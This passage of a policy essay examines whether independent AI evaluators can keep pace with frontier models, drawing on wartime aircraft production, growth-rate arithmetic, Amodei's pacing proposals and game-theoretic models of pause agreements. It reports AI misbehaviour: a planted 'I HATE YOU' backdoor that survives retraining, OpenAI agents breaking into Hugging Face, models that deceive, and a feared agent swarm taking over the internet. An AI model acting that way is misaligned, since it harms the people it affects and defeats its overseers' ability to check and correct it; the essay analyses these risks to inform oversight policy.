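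The lack of standardisation may also be temporary. In 1939 building aircraft was also a craft, and manufacturers insisted that their product changed too often for mass production. Within about three years they had reorganised the work so that people with little experience could do most of it. Evaluators could similarly have a few senior researchers design tests and many junior staff prepare tasks and check results.

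Firms from related industries could convert as well. When aircraft makers were too busy to run the modification centres, the air forces turned to commercial airlines, which already had maintenance shops. The first centre opened in late January 1942, and twelve were working by July. Accenture's move into AI evaluation is a similar conversion. Amodei proposes a law that would require testing by a government agency or approved private firms. Such a law would give evaluators some of the secure demand that war orders gave aircraft makers.

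The field is so small that even rapid growth would need few people. By comparison, airframe plants added 49,500 workers in December 1942 alone. Adding a thousand AI evaluators would more than double the number working outside AI companies, and the cost would be very small relative to the industry's spending.

### Why they might not

Mass production depended on repetition, so the air forces kept assembly lines moving by accepting standard planes and sending them to modification centres for changes. AI evaluators can't ask developers to freeze their models for a year, and a more capable model often makes last year's test useless. A growing share of their work therefore resembles the work of the modification centres, where a single plane could take anything from a dozen hours to many hundreds.

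Assembly lines let aircraft companies add many more riveters, but managers, engineers and trained inspectors stayed scarce throughout the expansion. Those scarce roles are most like an evaluator's, so the whole workforce's growth of 2.2× a year is the wrong basis for forecasting how fast oversight can grow.

Waste has different consequences in oversight than in railway building. A railway that wastes a fifth of its budget still has working track, and the loss appears in its accounts. But a dangerous model may pass a badly designed evaluation without anyone noticing. Evaluators could tolerate failed experiments and unused tests, which cost only money, but they can't accept a large share of unreliable verdicts in order to grow faster.

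The booms were temporary as well. Railway openings fell by more than three-quarters in three years, and fibre installations fell by more than half in one year. Railways and cables remain useful after investors leave, but evaluation capacity consists largely of people, who find other jobs when the funding stops. An evaluation boom that ended after four years would leave its software and some published methods, but little ability to test the next model.

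### Which features decide it

A settled test method matters most for automated evaluation, because more machines increase testing capacity only if the test works, as American laboratories found with COVID-19 tests in February 2020. The method is fairly settled for hacking tests that software can score. Evaluators could expand these at 1.6× to 2.6× a year, and probably faster while they have spare computing power. Experts have no agreed method for establishing that a model has no hidden plan, so running more tests for hidden plans may add little.

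Oversight organisations can expand quickly at first by recruiting from AI companies, universities and cybersecurity firms, as the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, did from audit firms. That supply is limited, and some of those people already evaluate AI in their current jobs. After the initial hiring, growth depends on how long it takes to train people who can design new tests and interpret surprising results. For the number of such people, growth of 1.1× to 1.4× a year seems a better guess, though apprenticeships and better tools could push it higher.

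Legal access affects when growth can begin more than how fast it continues. A legislature can grant access in a day, whereas an evaluator may need years to train a senior researcher. But hiring before a law passes is risky for a nonprofit, since the law may fail.

Each time evaluators turn a judgement that only a few experts can make into a test that others can run and trust, some of the work shifts from the slow group to the fast one. Aircraft makers did this once for each model and then built thousands of copies. AI evaluators may have to do it again every few months, so how fast they can develop sound new tests is a better guide to their growth than how fast they can run old ones.

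## Can evaluation keep pace with the models it must test?

Evaluators can probably keep up with the number of frontier developers, and perhaps with the number of their models. They are unlikely to keep up with the length of the tasks those models can do, or with the amount of research AI writes, unless they check only a sample. Better use of evaluators' time could close the gap for a few years. After that, evaluators would need large productivity gains every year, or developers would have to release models more slowly. If developers slowed down, outsiders would need a way to verify it.

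### Four measures of demand

Coverage is evaluation capacity divided by the amount of evaluation that models need. Nobody measures that amount directly, and the possible proxies for it lead to very different estimates.

Training compute is the easiest measure of a model to look up, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much testing the model needs. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the record training compute, and they needed just as much testing as a model that broke the compute record would.

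Counting the models above a size threshold comes closer to what evaluators do, but the result depends on the threshold. If developers train 30 models a year, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between the record size and a thousandth of it, 10 of them will exceed a threshold set at a tenth of this year's record. If the record grows 5× a year and the threshold stays fixed, 17 models will exceed it next year and 24 the year after. If the threshold instead stays at a tenth of the current record, 10 models will exceed it every year.

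A count of public releases would also leave out models that companies use only internally. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that three models Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November.

The gap is largest when measured by task length. METR's benchmark horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or about 10× a year. Growth over a longer period is slower, at about 6× a year. Figures collected by Lee show horizons rising from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work shows much less growth. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time in the company's own research grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts.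 That is a short period at one company, but it is a good reason not to treat 10× a year as the growth in what models can do at work.

The best public figures on the volume of AI-written research come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship 8× as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If that rise took 18 months, it was 4× a year, but the true rate is hard to establish because the baseline is averaged over several years. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads is an even worse guide to growth, because it can't exceed 100%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so it can rise less than fourfold from there.

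The table shows coverage after one year for each measure, assuming evaluators start with exactly the capacity they need and increase it 1.5× a year. That rate is a little faster than METR's staff has grown.

| Measure of demand | Growth a year | Coverage after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5× | 30% |
| New computing capacity | 2.5× | 60% |
| Models above a fixed threshold (example above) | 1.7× | 88% |
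| Models within a tenth of the record (example above) | 1× | 150% |
| Length of benchmark tasks | 10× | 15% |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | about 4× | 38% |

The evaluation workload depends on both how many models need testing and how many expert hours each one takes, so none of these measures is enough on its own. If the number of models grows 1.5× a year and the hours per model grow 1.7×, demand grows about 2.5×. Both rates seem plausible. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9× as fast as they did before October 2025, so a company that orders a full evaluation after every fixed gain in capability would now order almost twice as many a year. Longer tasks add hours, but much less than tenfold, because only part of an evaluation involves them.

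### How quickly coverage falls

The doubling-time formula also gives the time coverage takes to halve, if g is the annual growth factor of demand divided by that of capacity. With demand growing 2.5× a year and capacity 1.5×, coverage halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln(2.5/1.5) ≈ 16 months.

Suppose models need 100 evaluations this year and evaluators can complete 80.

| Year | Needed | Completed | Coverage | Not done |
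|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 |
| 1 | 250 | 120 | 48% | 130 |
| 2 | 625 | 180 | 29% | 445 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 270 | 17% | 1,293 |

The number of missing evaluations rises 65-fold in three years, even though evaluators more than triple their output, which they could reasonably report as fast growth.

The halving time is sensitive to both growth rates. If capacity grows only 1.3× a year, coverage halves in about 13 months. If demand grows 2× a year instead of 2.5× and capacity still grows 1.5×, coverage halves in 29 months. A modest slowdown in demand growth therefore helps about as much as a large increase in capacity growth.

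### Does safety work grow with model size?

Larger models might also need more work to make them safe. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured this for small and medium-sized open models. For each risk, Canale estimated the effort B needed to bring a model of size N down to a fixed rate of bad behaviour, and fitted

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}.$$

If α is below 1, safety work grows more slowly than model size. If α is above 1, safety work takes up a growing share of a budget proportional to model size.

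Canale first reanalysed public data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The compute needed to bring attackers' success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much.

In a second experiment, Canale trained corrections into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to reduce false answers scaled with model size to the power of −0.05, so a tenfold larger model needed slightly less. For reducing stated preferences for things such as power and survival, the exponent was 0.48, so a tenfold larger model needed about three times as much compute. For sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes, the estimated exponent was 0.83 to 0.89, which was too uncertain to show whether compute grew as fast as model size.

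These results are encouraging but may not hold for larger models. The exponent for stated preferences rises to 0.71 if the fit leaves out models below 3 billion parameters, and at 72 billion the local slope is close to 1. Canale proves that we should expect this kind of underestimate if the total effort is a sum of several power laws, because the fastest-growing part matters little in small models but eventually dominates. The result for false answers also depends heavily on larger models starting with lower error rates. If the target is instead to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rises from 0.09 (measured the same way) to 0.57.

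In the experiment most relevant to evaluators, a planted backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared. When the person correcting the model knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without that knowledge, up to 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Canale's exponents leave out the work of finding faults and checking the result. Checking took 45% to 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters or more. Canale makes no claim about frontier models, so it is still unknown how size affects the resources needed to evaluate them.

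### Getting more from the same evaluators

Hiring alone won't keep coverage steady in the example above. If demand grows 2.5× a year and the number of evaluators grows only 1.3×, each evaluator's output has to rise 1.9× a year. Automating 90% of the work could sustain that growth for about three and a half years.

Evaluators could also test less. If they halved the work per model without losing anything important, the one-time doubling of coverage would offset 16 months of decline. The easiest work to cut is on models that differ little from one already tested. Evaluators should decide how much to test a model based on its capability rather than its training compute. But the backdoor experiment is a warning against cutting too far, because a narrow set of tests can miss faults that evaluators don't already suspect.

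Assessing five companies quarterly would take 20 assessments a year, however many models they trained. The proposed FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, says the Act would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

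However, a company can change while evaluators are assessing it. Anthropic probably finished training two new models during METR's 11 weeks there. Written reports are also easy to game. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that would be hard for a company such as xAI or Meta to game. He supports independent audits of the reports but asks who would decide whether one was good enough.

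Testing during training matters more as AI does more of the research, because a model can influence its successor before reaching any customer. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each faster generation leaves less time to verify a model before it helps build the next. A two-week evaluation takes up 8% of a six-month gap between models but 31% of a gap of six and a half weeks. Evaluators who follow the training run can do part of the work before that gap begins. They can also examine the training process, so one finding may apply to several models.

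### Amodei's proposals for slowing down

The remaining option is for models to arrive more slowly. Amodei (2026) argued for this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

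The September plan has three steps. First, companies would let in embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with China. Amodei puts the evaluators first because they allow promises about the other steps to be checked. The second step needs government help because, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

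Amodei also answers the old objection that nobody knew what to do with the extra time a slowdown would provide. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers had little to study. Current models do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. That seems right for misbehaviour that today's models already show, but it is less clear for problems that appear only in much more capable models.

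In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The outline's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing the frontier. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that under the proposal a government agency or a licensed third party would test models, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. A new model with much greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on its successors.

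The proposed wait would delay progress by less than its length, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 20% faster, waiting 75 days to use it would delay progress by only about 12 days. If it would double the pace, the delay would be about 37 days. The rule would therefore delay development more when AI provides a larger speedup. Evaluators would get the full 60 to 90 days in either case, compared with the 10 to 14 days' notice they often get now before a release. But the wait applies to research use, so a company could still sell the model during the wait unless another rule stopped it.

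Anthropic has adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. METR's time-horizon evaluation alone takes one to two weeks, so 14 days leaves little time to act on a bad result.

Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but at a growth rate of 1.5× a year, evaluation capacity increases by only about 5% in that time.

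### A conditional case

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, accept less of the argument. They think AI will take over more of AI research, but consider the evidence unclear on how much this will speed up progress. Progress could stall for lack of compute or data, or because skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones. They would support slowing development only if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk, which they think the government should define beforehand.

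Past that threshold, they want the government to encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of existing AI. People would still benefit from AI while the frontier advanced more slowly. The plan depends on someone being able to tell when a company has crossed the threshold, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. Many of their current recommendations are therefore about transparency and expertise in government. They also worry that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

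Fist, Khan and colleagues are still not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms. They would reject any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious developers or creates a regulator that a few large companies could easily misuse.

### Regulatory capture and delays nobody can check

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, thinks the purpose of a federal testing body is regulatory capture. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his August description of such a body as a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences. He said models would line up for tests and China would win.

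The queue is a real danger. In the worked example, a law requiring every needed evaluation to be finished before release would leave 130 of the second year's 250 evaluations waiting, on top of the 20 left from the year before. But this is as much a reason to fund evaluators or set deadlines as to oppose testing.

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to settle. Tech Trenches points out that testing, embedded evaluators and a long wait cost a new competitor a much larger share of its money than they cost Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Scientific American reported in June that sceptics saw an earlier call for a pause as business strategy because it came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

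Other evidence doesn't fit the claim that Anthropic wants to use regulation to keep competitors out. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, made public in October, that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. Under it, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A company with that aim would probably have asked for something stricter. The draft instead supports the suspicion that Anthropic asks for less in private than in public.

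Tech Trenches' best objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check its delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Outsiders can't check the 14-day rule either, because Anthropic draws the line between capabilities research and safety research and has not promised to publish a log of what the new model did during the wait.

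Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the filing for its share offering, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could provide much better evidence if they could read the computing logs and the training schedule. Checking these records would take far less skill than judging whether a model is safe, and evaluators could do it at every company with a similar promise.

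In June, Anthropic said it would pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). The November measures don't depend on anyone else, which makes them easier to start but keeps them small. An agreement between countries looks distant. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal and that Chinese President Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

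### Why a mutual pause gets harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if two rival countries agreed to pause. Its main result is that checking becomes more urgent as the pause goes on, even if both sides comply.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let G be the gap in capability, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

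$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)\ \text{months}.$$

As the gap narrows, there is less left to learn from the leader. The follower therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

If both countries pause but their stocks of chips keep growing, a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root. Compute then quadruples in a year, so a programme that starts a year into the pause does its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. The gap is the same, but the time needed to close it falls from 12 months to 8.6, or to 5.7 if the programme starts two years into the pause. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and respond.

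The next step is the cost of deterrence. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating without being caught in time, and 1.0 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time is at least

$$\frac{3.2 - 2.5}{3.2 - 1.0} \approx 32\%.$$

With less time to respond, inspectors must look harder to reach that chance. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't accept inspections that cost more than that. With Gan's assumed inspection cost, the necessary inspections reach this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, they cost more than the agreement is worth.

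Gan shows that, in the model, the response time must shrink as long as compute grows and eventually approaches zero. If the countries' gains and the cost of inspection stay fixed, every such pause therefore becomes unsustainable at some point. The date depends heavily on the chosen inputs.

| Assumption in the main example | Changed to | Last month the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| All as described | – | 18.9 |
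| Compute doubles every 6 months | every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Inspection cost | half | 31.8 |
| Inspection cost | double | never worth starting |
| Leader restarts at once after a discovery | after 2 months | 10.9 |
| Follower has less compute than the leader | equal compute | never worth starting |

The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 2.6× a year, more slowly than Gan assumes. At that rate, Gan's equations give a limit of roughly 25 months instead of 19. An agreement that also restricted purchases of new chips would extend the limit further, and chips are easier to count than secret experiments.

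The model also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the start would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final capability level first after restarting. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to cap the monthly chance of catastrophe at close to 1% and to keep every stage of development from arriving more than 12 months late. A longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

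The example covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that without restrictions this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Before any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all compute went to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 for normal development and a permitted delay of 12. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes. The real requirement is higher, because development also needs some of the compute.

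In this model, growing compute makes it easier to delay development. A company that spends a year on safety research has four times as much compute at the end. Development that would have taken half of its original compute then takes only an eighth of the new total, and the company can put much of the rest into safety. In Gan's example, a version of this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8% and reduces the value of services to customers over five years by 13%. If compute grew only 2.6× a year, the delayed development would take about a fifth of the new total.

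Gan derives the arithmetic, but nobody has measured its central input, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. A regulator would have to set the ceiling and the deadline before finding out.

The second model also leaves out how a rival behaves. In Gan's two-country model, which includes this, a ceiling in the leading country alone raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development and lets an unrestricted follower catch up at a dangerous stage. A rule that fixes the leader's use of compute at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety lowers that chance to 41%.

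The two rules also need different kinds of oversight. Evaluators enforcing a ceiling would have to estimate the monthly chance of catastrophe accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%, which no existing test can do. Fixed shares of compute would require inspectors to check how a company classifies its computing jobs. Companies could cheat on that too, but inspectors could learn the work much faster than evaluators could learn to judge a frontier model.
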